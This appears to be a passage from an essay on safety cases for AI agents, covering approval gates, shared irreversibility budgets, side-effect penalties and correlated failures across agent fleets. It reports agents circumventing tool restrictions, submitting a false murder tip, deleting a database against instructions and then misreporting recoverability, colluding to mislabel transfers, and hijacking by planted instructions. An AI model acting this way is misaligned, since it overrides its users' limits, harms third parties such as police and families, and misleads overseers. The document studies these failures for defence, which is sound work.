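|---|---|---|
| 0% | $29,700 | $148,000 |
| 90% | $2,970 | $14,800 |
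| 98.3% | $500 | $2,500 |
| 99% | $300 | $1,480 |

If review catches 90%, the agent still fails, so Nagaraj and Lee are right that ordinary review isn't enough here. If review catches 99%, the agent passes without any prevention. Two reviewers who each catch 90% would together catch 99% if their mistakes were unrelated, but in practice they would probably miss some of the same things, such as a fake invoice that looks genuine to both. Under the theorem, then, review can work, but it has to be very good.

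An irreversible action can't be rolled back, but it can be reviewed beforehand. Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives reversible and irreversible threats the same verdict, but a stricter standard for irreversible ones would make sense because the company can't correct a mistake about them later.

### Approval before execution

If the clinic's agent can't delete a patient's folder until a member of staff approves, Nagaraj and Lee would probably count that as prevention. Their examples of prevention are a permission the agent can't hold, and a separate path for irreversible actions that has its own authorisation and doesn't run through an agent.

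Approval and review both rely on a person to spot a bad action, but they fail differently when that person is busy. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, reviewers can examine only so many actions, and the rest go ahead. With an approval rule, unexamined actions wait. If the clinic's staff approve at most 20 deletions a day, the agent can delete at most 20 folders a day however badly it behaves, and an assessor can check this limit on exposure.

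Requiring staff approval prevents unauthorised deletions, but it doesn't set a comparable limit on harmful deletions that staff approve by mistake. The clinic can only estimate how many of those there will be. If the agent asks to delete 1,000 folders a year, ten of the requests are wrong and the staff catch nine of those, one patient still loses her folder. The staff may also catch fewer mistakes as they get used to clicking "approve".

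The staff also need to know what they are approving. An agent could describe a permanent deletion as "tidying up old files". Mohammadi proposes that trusted software outside the agent classify each action by the tool it uses and the request it sends. The software would treat any action it doesn't recognise as the most harmful type that fits. A hijacked agent then couldn't get a non-refundable payment through by calling it refundable.

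### What "structurally impossible" means

It is fairly easy to make an action impossible for an agent with only a few narrow tools. For example, an agent that can only read a calendar and propose appointments can't delete a database.

Permanent deletion is much harder to prevent when an agent has general tools. Suppose a clinic removes the delete command from an agent that can still write and run programs. The agent can overwrite a file with blanks, shorten the time for which the system keeps backups, or email the IT department to request that a folder be deleted. The clinic therefore has to block permanent deletion by any method, not just by the delete command. For example, the storage system could keep every old version for 30 days and prevent any account the agent can reach from changing that rule. Deletion would then be reversible for 30 days, whichever tool the agent used.

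Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows how agents get around limits that block only one route. In one group of cases, Claude used link-shortening services to bypass limits in its web-fetching tool. In others, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

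Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Cutting the connection blocks both the known routes and those nobody has thought of, provided the agent can't restore it. But it rules out any test that needs the live web, and a clinic can't protect its patients this way if it wants its agent to email them.

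The clinic also can't list every irreversible act that an unrestricted agent might attempt. In a related result about insurance, Xu and colleagues prove that the number of past jobs an insurer needs to price an agent's risk grows with the number of features that describe a job. Fixed permissions and a maximum job length keep that number finite. Without such limits, nobody can check the agent's scope or the claim that it *cannot* do something irreversible.

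### The false murder tip

The catastrophes Nagaraj and Lee consider are losses of money, but an irreversible action may cost almost nothing. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects tips for the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder listed on the site. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

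Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). This was 81 days after the tip. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) highlights the police's complaint that the company took months to tell them.

Anthropic says the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier. The police responded that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and investigators. They also said technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

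Anthropic's assessment fits what happened, since tip lines presumably get false tips from people too, and one more in a spam folder does little damage. But if the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted days of work, raised a family's hopes or cast suspicion on an innocent person. A spam filter that Anthropic didn't control prevented this. Nobody warned the police in time to stop them from acting on the tip, so its recoverability would have been close to zero.

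If a safety case rates only outcomes, this incident counts as negligible. It would get the same rating if Anthropic's own safeguards had reliably stopped the tip, although the risk of another such incident would then be much lower. The safety case should therefore also record how far the act got and what stopped it.

The report also gives no basis for estimating how often such acts occur. Rijo points out that it omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed and the share of runs with unintended behaviour.

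### Measuring what an action rules out

AI researchers have tried to measure side effects without pricing them, by asking what an action makes impossible. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). It compares the situations that an agent can still reach after acting with those it could have reached from a baseline, such as the situation if it had done nothing:

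penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R₀(s) − R₁(s), 0)

Here N is the number of possible situations and Σ sums over all of them. R₀(s) is how easily the agent could reach situation s from the baseline, and R₁(s) is how easily it can reach s after acting. In the simplest version, R₀(s) and R₁(s) are each 1 if the agent can reach s at all and 0 if not.

Suppose a file can be in use, archived or permanently deleted. While the file is in use, an agent can bring about all three states. Archiving the file gets a penalty of 0, because the agent can move it back. Deleting the file rules out two of the three states, so the penalty is 2/3. The agent learns to avoid deletion without anyone telling it what the file is worth.

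This is also the measure's weakness, because it counts all situations equally. Suppose ten files can each be present or permanently deleted, giving 1,024 possible situations. The first deletion rules out half of them, for a penalty of 0.5, whether the file holds a lunch menu or the only copy of a medical history. The second deletion adds only 0.25, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. An agent that had already deleted nine menus would therefore incur almost no penalty for deleting the medical history.

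The choice of baseline can also cause strange behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent whose task was to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke. With one baseline, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. In another test, a person was about to eat sushi from a belt. Eating sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares outcomes with the starting situation has a reason to stop the person. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

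Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), looks at goals instead of situations. The designer gives the agent some extra goals, which may even be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent maximises

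task reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve extra goal i afterwards, and λ (lambda) sets how cautious it is. Suppose λ is 0.5 and there are two extra goals, reading the old file and having free storage.

| Action | Task reward | Ability to read the file | Ability to free storage | Total change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
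| Archive the file | 5 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Delete the file | 6 | 0 | 9 | 15 | −1.5 |

Deleting the file has the highest task reward, but the agent archives it. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, which is meant to discourage an agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later tested the method in a more complex game. A single randomly generated extra goal was enough to prevent many side effects while the agent still completed its task. But Stuart Armstrong found that an agent could get around the method by building a helper to do the damage while the agent's own abilities stayed the same.

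A bigger problem for a safety case is that the penalty depends on the agent's abilities, not on those of the people it affects. After emailing a patient's diagnosis to her employer, the agent can do everything it could do before, so the penalty may be close to zero. The same goes for the false murder tip. Relative reachability could register the tip, since nobody can return to a world where it was never sent, but it would treat signing up for a newsletter the same way.

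Later work takes other people into account. Krakovna and colleagues' *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for staying able to do tasks that someone might want done later. *Be Considerate* (2022), by Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, has an agent consider how its actions affect what others can do in the future. These approaches are closer to what matters to the patient, but someone still has to decide whose options count and how much.

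These measures work in small simulated worlds, where a program can calculate what the agent could do next, but an agent on the internet has too many possible situations for that. Even if someone could estimate the penalty, a patient couldn't interpret a limit such as "no action may score above 0.1". The measures may help train more careful agents, but they don't yet provide a unit for an upper limit on harm.

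### The value of waiting

Economists approach irreversible decisions differently. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered projects such as building on wild land, where waiting might reveal that the land is more valuable than it seemed. Keeping a choice open has extra value, called quasi-option value, when new information may arrive before the final decision. This value can be measured in any unit, including hours of work or years of health.

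Suppose the clinic's agent proposes to delete a set of old scans. Deleting them now would save the staff 10 hours of work, and deleting them in a year would save 8. There is a 30% chance that a study will show that the scans are useful, in which case keeping them would save 30 hours of repeat scanning. Otherwise they are worthless.

If the clinic will learn nothing in the coming year, it should delete the scans now, because that saves 10 hours and keeping them saves 0.3 × 30 = 9 hours on average. If the study will report within the year, the clinic can wait, then keep the scans if they are useful and delete them if not. That saves 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 8 = 14.6 hours on average. The quasi-option value is how much more the clinic expects to save by keeping the scans when it will learn the result than when it won't, which is 14.6 − 9 = 5.6 hours. Leaving this value out would make irreversible deletion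 look better than it is.

The calculation gives a good reason to delay irreversible acts, but it needs a probability and a value for each outcome, and people disagree about what value to assign to a leaked diagnosis or a death. Waiting can also be irreversible. If the clinic's agent detects a likely overdose and waits an hour for approval to alert a doctor, the patient may die. A rule that stops an agent before every irreversible act therefore needs exceptions for emergencies, or someone who can answer approval requests immediately.

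### Do agents recognise irreversible steps?

Permissions and approvals would matter less if agents reliably stopped before doing something they couldn't undo. Newer models do this better than older ones. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a failure rate of 0.8% for that model in one evaluation, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

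In another evaluation, set in Anthropic's coding software, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 40% to 48% of the time. These tests were prefilled, meaning they began with part of the model's output already written. This may make a destructive next step more likely, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary sessions. But a real agent can also be partway through a bad plan, and the gap between 0.8% and 18% suggests that a model's caution depends heavily on the steps that came before.

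The notes also report that, in Anthropic's monitoring, Claude circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. At those rates, 10 million completions could still include up to 1,000 circumventions and 20 unauthorised transfers, plus any that the monitoring missed.

A destructive action in a test doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the danger or recognised it and went ahead. Fortune mentions another case from Anthropic's October report, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. A clear warning on the form might have helped if the model didn't recognise that submitting was the final step, but only a block would have stopped it if it recognised this and still prioritised finishing the task.

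An agent can also be wrong about what is reversible. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions not to change anything. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. The opposite mistake would be worse, since an agent that wrongly treats a file as backed up has less reason to avoid deleting it.

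Software outside the agent can look for irreversible steps instead. Xu and colleagues use rules to give each logged action a danger score, then multiply it by a rating of how irreversible the action is, so an action that only reads data scores zero. Removing irreversibility weakened the ranking more than removing any of the other four factors in the score. On 5,000 coding sessions, the score ranked a dangerous session above a safe one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for a neural network trained on the same kind of logs.

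Neither the agent nor a score is reliable enough to decide alone which actions need approval, partly because the same command can be harmless on one system and irreversible on another, depending on the backups. The clinic knows its backup schedule, so it can decide in advance which of its systems need an approval rule.

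## Adding up harm across agents, users and time

If a clinic's staff approve at most 20 permanent folder deletions a day, its agent can still delete 7,300 folders a year. If 50 clinics use the same agent under the same rule, the total can reach 365,000. A limit per action, agent or day limits the total only if the number of actions, agents and days is also limited.

### One email or a year of emails

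A harm that is very unlikely in any one interaction can be almost certain over a year of interactions. For this reason, Gasiola and colleagues think the choice of which event to assess creates an opportunity for risk hacking.

Suppose the clinic's agent sends one email in 50,000 to the wrong person, and sends 100,000 emails a year. The chance that a given email goes astray, h, is 0.002%. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of T emails goes astray is

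1 − (1 − h)<sup>T</sup> = 1 − (1 − 0.00002)<sup>100,000</sup> ≈ 86%

The yearly chance of at least one misdirected email would fall to 1% only if the agent misdirected no more than about one email in 10 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 30 million tests without an error, which is as many emails as the clinic sends in 300 years.

Mistakes may also come in batches. Suppose the agent misdirects emails only when its address book is corrupted, and then misdirects 100 at once. If this happens once in 50 years, the average is still two wrong emails a year, but the chance of any in a given year is only 2%. A developer who reported only that chance would make this agent look far safer than the first one, even though it leaks as much on average, and all at once. The safety case should therefore give the expected total for the year and a limit for a bad year, as well as the chance of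 at least one failure.

Low rates already produce large totals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, Claude's replies had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. That rate would meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 conversations, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases. The 0.076% measures potential rather than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief in only 0.048% of conversations, which they consider a lower bound because people who act on bad advice may never come back to say so.

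### A shared account for irreversible actions

Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler propose a way to limit the total directly. Their example is a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company is willing to risk a total of $250,000 in a trading day. Then a supplier's price alert gives every agent a good reason to buy immediately. If all 50 placed the largest order allowed, they would commit $2.5 million without any agent breaking its limit.

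The irreversibility budget is a running account that all the agents share. It works as follows:

1. An agent proposes an order. Software outside the agent calculates a charge for the loss that the company might not recover. In the simulation this is 52% of the price, so a $50,000 order has a charge of $26,000.
2. The software checks whether the charge fits in the agent's own account, the account of the workflow it belongs to, and the company's account.
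3. If it fits in all three, the software reserves the amount before the order goes out. Without this step, two agents could each see $30,000 left in the account and both spend $26,000.
4. When the order goes through, the reservation becomes a charge. If the agent cancels the order, the software releases the money.
5. If the charge doesn't fit, the software refuses the order or refers it to a person.

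Nine orders of $50,000 use $234,000 of the company's budget. A tenth would bring the total to $260,000, so the software blocks it, even though the agent is allowed to place orders of that size.

Mohammadi simulated the company's trading day 300 times. The 50 agents exceeded the $250,000 tolerance in every run with only the individual limits, but in none with the shared budget. The difference grew with the number of agents.

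| Agents | Average exposure, individual limits only | Average exposure, shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

The shared budget leaves about half the tolerance unused because the software charges it cautiously. Each order uses up 52% of its value from the budget, but the company loses only 25% on average.

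Simpler controls did worse than the shared budget. One was an emergency stop that halted all the agents once their losses reached the tolerance. Exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance with instant information, but reached 2.2 times when news of losses arrived a twentieth of a day late, because the agents had already placed the orders by then. In another test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the individual limits. All of it got through under those limits, compared with $459,000 under the shared budget.

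The budget also blocks useful work. It let through all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of the orders in the rush that followed, and later orders had to wait until the budget was renewed. Because the budget renews, the ceiling on total charges rises over time. A budget of $250,000 a day allows $62.5 million in charges over 250 trading days, and a patient attacker can spread a theft over several days.

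Some risk budgets cover a single agent's task. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), software compares the estimated risk of an agent's next step with the remaining budget, and has the agent pick another action if the step would exceed it. This can stop one agent from taking many small risks in a row. But if 1,000 tasks each have their own budget, the total risk can still reach 1,000 times the budget for one task.

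### Declared charges and actual losses

The shared account can guarantee that charges never exceed $250,000, as long as the software correctly identifies each agent and keeps the accounts synchronised. Mohammadi distinguishes this from a limit on actual losses, which holds only if the charges are right. Several further simulations show how losses can exceed their limit even when charges stay within theirs.

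| Conditions | Runs in which actual losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Charges at half the correct level | 32% |
| Colluding agents label final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| Average recovery falls from 75% to 25% during the rush | 59% |
| The same fall, with charges raised a tenth of the way into the rush | 39% |

Charges that are too low are more dangerous than charges that are too high, because nobody notices that they are too low until losses occur. When charges were four times the correct level, only 5% of the proposed spending went ahead, which the company would soon notice.

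The fall in recovery is harder to prevent. Suppose the agents fill the whole account during the rush. The $250,000 in charges then corresponds to about $481,000 of orders. If the company recovers only a quarter of that, it loses about $361,000. Each charge was reasonable for an ordinary day, but the event that made everyone buy also made the purchases harder to reverse. Raising the charges helped only if it happened almost immediately, and it was useless after a delay of a fifth of the rush.

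Mohammadi looked for evidence of shared triggers in 38,452 public records of agents' actions in tests. When agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction, an average of 84% of them took the same kind of outside action, such as sending a message or making a payment. This is good evidence that agents act together, and the shared account can handle that. It doesn't show that their losses also become harder to recover at the same time, which broke the limit in the simulation.

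### A budget for leaks and false statements

The experiment measures only money. Mohammadi suggests using a vector of charges where losses have no common unit, but does not test one. Each kind of harm would have its own budget, and an action would go ahead only if it stayed within all of them. Each budget would need a unit, a period, a limit and a way to calculate the charge before the action happens.

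This could work fairly well for records. If the charity divides its records among 80 copies of its agent, every copy can stay within its limit of 500 while together they leak all 40,000. A shared account could count each new record that any copy opens, and block all the copies once the total reaches 500. The database can count records as agents open them, but counting records that leave in messages would be less reliable, because the software might not recognise a donor's details after an agent has reworded them.

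Harm counted against the limit can be removed from the total if the agent never opened the record, but not after a stranger has read it. The amounts counted for each disclosure also can't reflect how disclosures combine. One agent might reveal a patient's postcode, another her date of birth and a third her sex. Latanya Sweeney estimated in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) that these three facts were probably enough to single out 87% of Americans. Three small amounts could therefore add up to much less than the actual harm. Differential privacy accounts for combined disclosures in published statistics, but it can't cover an agent's ordinary messages.

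Deception is harder to count against a limit, because the software would have to identify false statements, and if it could do that, it could block them. It could instead count the risk of deception in every conversation. Suppose, as before, that a health service expects at most 3 deceptive conversations in 10,000 and wants no more than 300 a year.

- Charging each conversation its 95% value at risk, as in the purchasing simulation, would not work. The chance of deception is far below 5%, so the charge is zero and the account never fills.
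- Charging the average, 0.0003 of a deceptive conversation, would fill the account after a million conversations.
- Charging the 95% expected shortfall, which is 0.0003 / 0.05 = 0.006, would fill it after 50,000 conversations, when the service should expect only 15 deceptive ones.

Adding the average to the account for each conversation is the most sensible option here, but it means the account only counts conversations. If the true rate of deception is 0.003 rather than the estimated 0.0003, the chatbot will have deceived patients in 3,000 conversations by the time the account shows 300. The software can enforce a limit on the number of conversations, but the limit on deception is only as reliable as the tests behind the 0.0003 estimate.

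A full account could also cause harm, because patients would lose the chatbot until January if the account filled in October. An attacker could fill it deliberately. Mohammadi would let a person approve exceptions from a separate allowance. In the simulation, this restored 93% of the orders after the rush and added $75,000 of exposure. A safety case that permits such exceptions has to add the allowance to the ceiling.

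### Agents that fail together

A bank with many unrelated loans is protected because only some of them are likely to go bad at once. Nagaraj and Lee show how much of this protection is lost when agents share a model. They calculate the reserve that would cover an agent's recoverable financial losses at the 99% level.

| Agents | Reserve per agent | Total reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,245 | $2,245 |
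| 256 that fail independently | $153 | About $39,000 |
| 256 that share a model | $782 | About $200,000 |

The expected loss is $59 per agent. With enough independent agents, the reserve per agent would fall to nearly that amount, because some agents' bad days would coincide with other agents' ordinary days. A shared model prevents this because one faulty update or successful attack can affect every agent on the same day. The dollar amounts are illustrative, as in the other simulations.

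The same reasoning applies to leaked records. Suppose each of 1,000 agents leaks an average of 0.1 records a day, and on one day in 200 a bad update makes every agent leak another 10. Together, the agents leak an average of 150 records a day. But half of the worst 1% of days have a bad update, so the average over those days is 1,000 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 10) = 5,100 records, or 5.1 per agent. If bad updates affected each agent independently, that average would be a little over 200 records in total. Adding more agents that share the model doesn't reduce the 5.1 records per agent.

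Different copies of a model do seem to make many of the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had groups of agents bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Errors by agents running the same model had a correlation ρ of about 0.70. The correction for correlated tests also gives the number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth:

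N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten agents, this gives 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4 independent agents. The measured value stayed near 1.4 whether there were 5 agents or 40, and the group was no more accurate than one agent. Agents running different models had a correlation of about 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2 independent agents. Begin and colleagues used small open models and questions built around common misconceptions, so the correlations may differ for leaks or deletions. Still, a clinic that uses ten copies of a model to check each other's work shouldn't count on ten independent checks. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this kind of shared failure "monoculture collapse".

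Buying models from several companies gives less protection than it would if the models' errors were independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations are weaker evidence than the identical wrong answers, because the paper calculates an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcomes. Two forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any fault.

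Agents can fail together even if their models have nothing in common. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that partly copy each other's behaviour. If each agent adds a share λ of the group's average harm to its own, the average grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − λ). With λ at 0.2 on a calm day, the factor is 1.25. If agents defer to each other more under pressure and λ rises to 0.8, the factor is 5, so the average harm quadruples. Dividing the agents into groups that don't interact would help, unless the groups come under pressure at the same time, as every clinic's agents might during a flu epidemic.

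An attack can also spread from one agent to another. Suppose each agent can contact ten others on average, and a hijacked agent has a 5% chance of hijacking each of them. Each hijacked agent then hijacks half an agent on average, and a typical outbreak stops after about two agents. If the chance is 20%, each hijacked agent hijacks two more on average, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of a large fleet. In the same model, splitting the fleet into ten isolated groups would limit the outbreak to about 8% of the fleet, unless the attacker starts in several groups at once.

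If permissions set the ceiling, nobody needs to estimate these correlations. When the charity's agents can open only 500 records in total, they can leak at most 500, whether they fail on the same day or different days.

### Harm that appears only in the total

The failures so far have been recognisable events, such as a leaked record or a lost payment. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) discuss harm from replies that are each acceptable on their own. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but after months of such replies, the user may find it harder to consider any other explanation.

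Counting failures would miss this harm because no single reply is a failure. The order of the replies also matters, since advice may be more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant, and one good reply could undo the effect of several earlier ones. Li and colleagues present the example as a possibility to investigate, and point out that repeated use can also help people. The assistant may make a lonely user more isolated, or the user may turn to it because they are already isolated. Sharma and colleagues found that distortion tended to escalate within the conversations they flagged, but they examined each conversation separately, so their study can't show what happens to a user over months.

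A limit per user, such as a cap on how long the assistant remembers earlier conversations, could help if the harm stays with the user. It works less well when the harm depends on the combined effect on many people. Suppose an assistant makes each of 10 million voters one percentage point more likely to choose one of two candidates. About 100,000 votes change sides, which shifts the margin by 200,000. If that candidate would otherwise lose by 20,000 votes, an effect of just over 0.1 points per voter is enough to change the result. A trial would need about 4 million people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably, so no developer could show that its assistant stays below a limit set at that level. Such a limit would also be a poor guide to the outcome, because the effects would cancel out if the assistant pushed half the voters towards each candidate.

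Some harm falls on people who never use the system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that many institutions depend on actions taking time and effort, and that AI can overwhelm these institutions by making those actions quick and easy. Suppose detectives can read 50 tips a day, and 2,000 people each ask an assistant to help them write one. Every tip is sincere and nobody sends more than one, but the detectives now have 40 days of reading, and a useful lead may go unread for weeks. The developer could limit the total number of messages its users send to one recipient through the assistant. This would protect the tip line from that assistant but not from its competitors, and it might block a tip from the only person who saw the crime.

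Harm to public trust is even harder to divide among users. Someone who reads about one chatbot lying to a patient may stop believing her own clinic's warnings, even if she has never used a chatbot. Thousands of undiscovered lies might not affect trust. A survey could measure the loss of trust, but it would be hard to say how much of it one developer caused, so a limit on lies per user doesn't set an upper limit on that loss.

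Rules for reporting incidents have the same difficulty adding up harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a set of reporting criteria on ten cases. One was the wave of non-consensual sexual deepfakes made with xAI's chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rate only level 2 or 3 for severity, so Gomez and colleagues group incidents with a common cause and assess them as one, as EU rules already require for computer failures at financial firms. Even as a group, the deepfakes reached only level 3 by the numbers on the severity scale. They did so in several categories at once, but the scale had no way to combine the categories.

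Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring ongoing harm the way banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused either, but a sudden rise would be reason to investigate.

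A tolerance gives the developer something to check without tracing each person's harm to a particular conversation. However, a developer who relies on one accepts the existing level as normal. If the alarm is set at 0.08% and the number of users doubles, a million people could show these signs without triggering it. The developer would need a second tolerance, for the number of people affected, to notice that the total had doubled.
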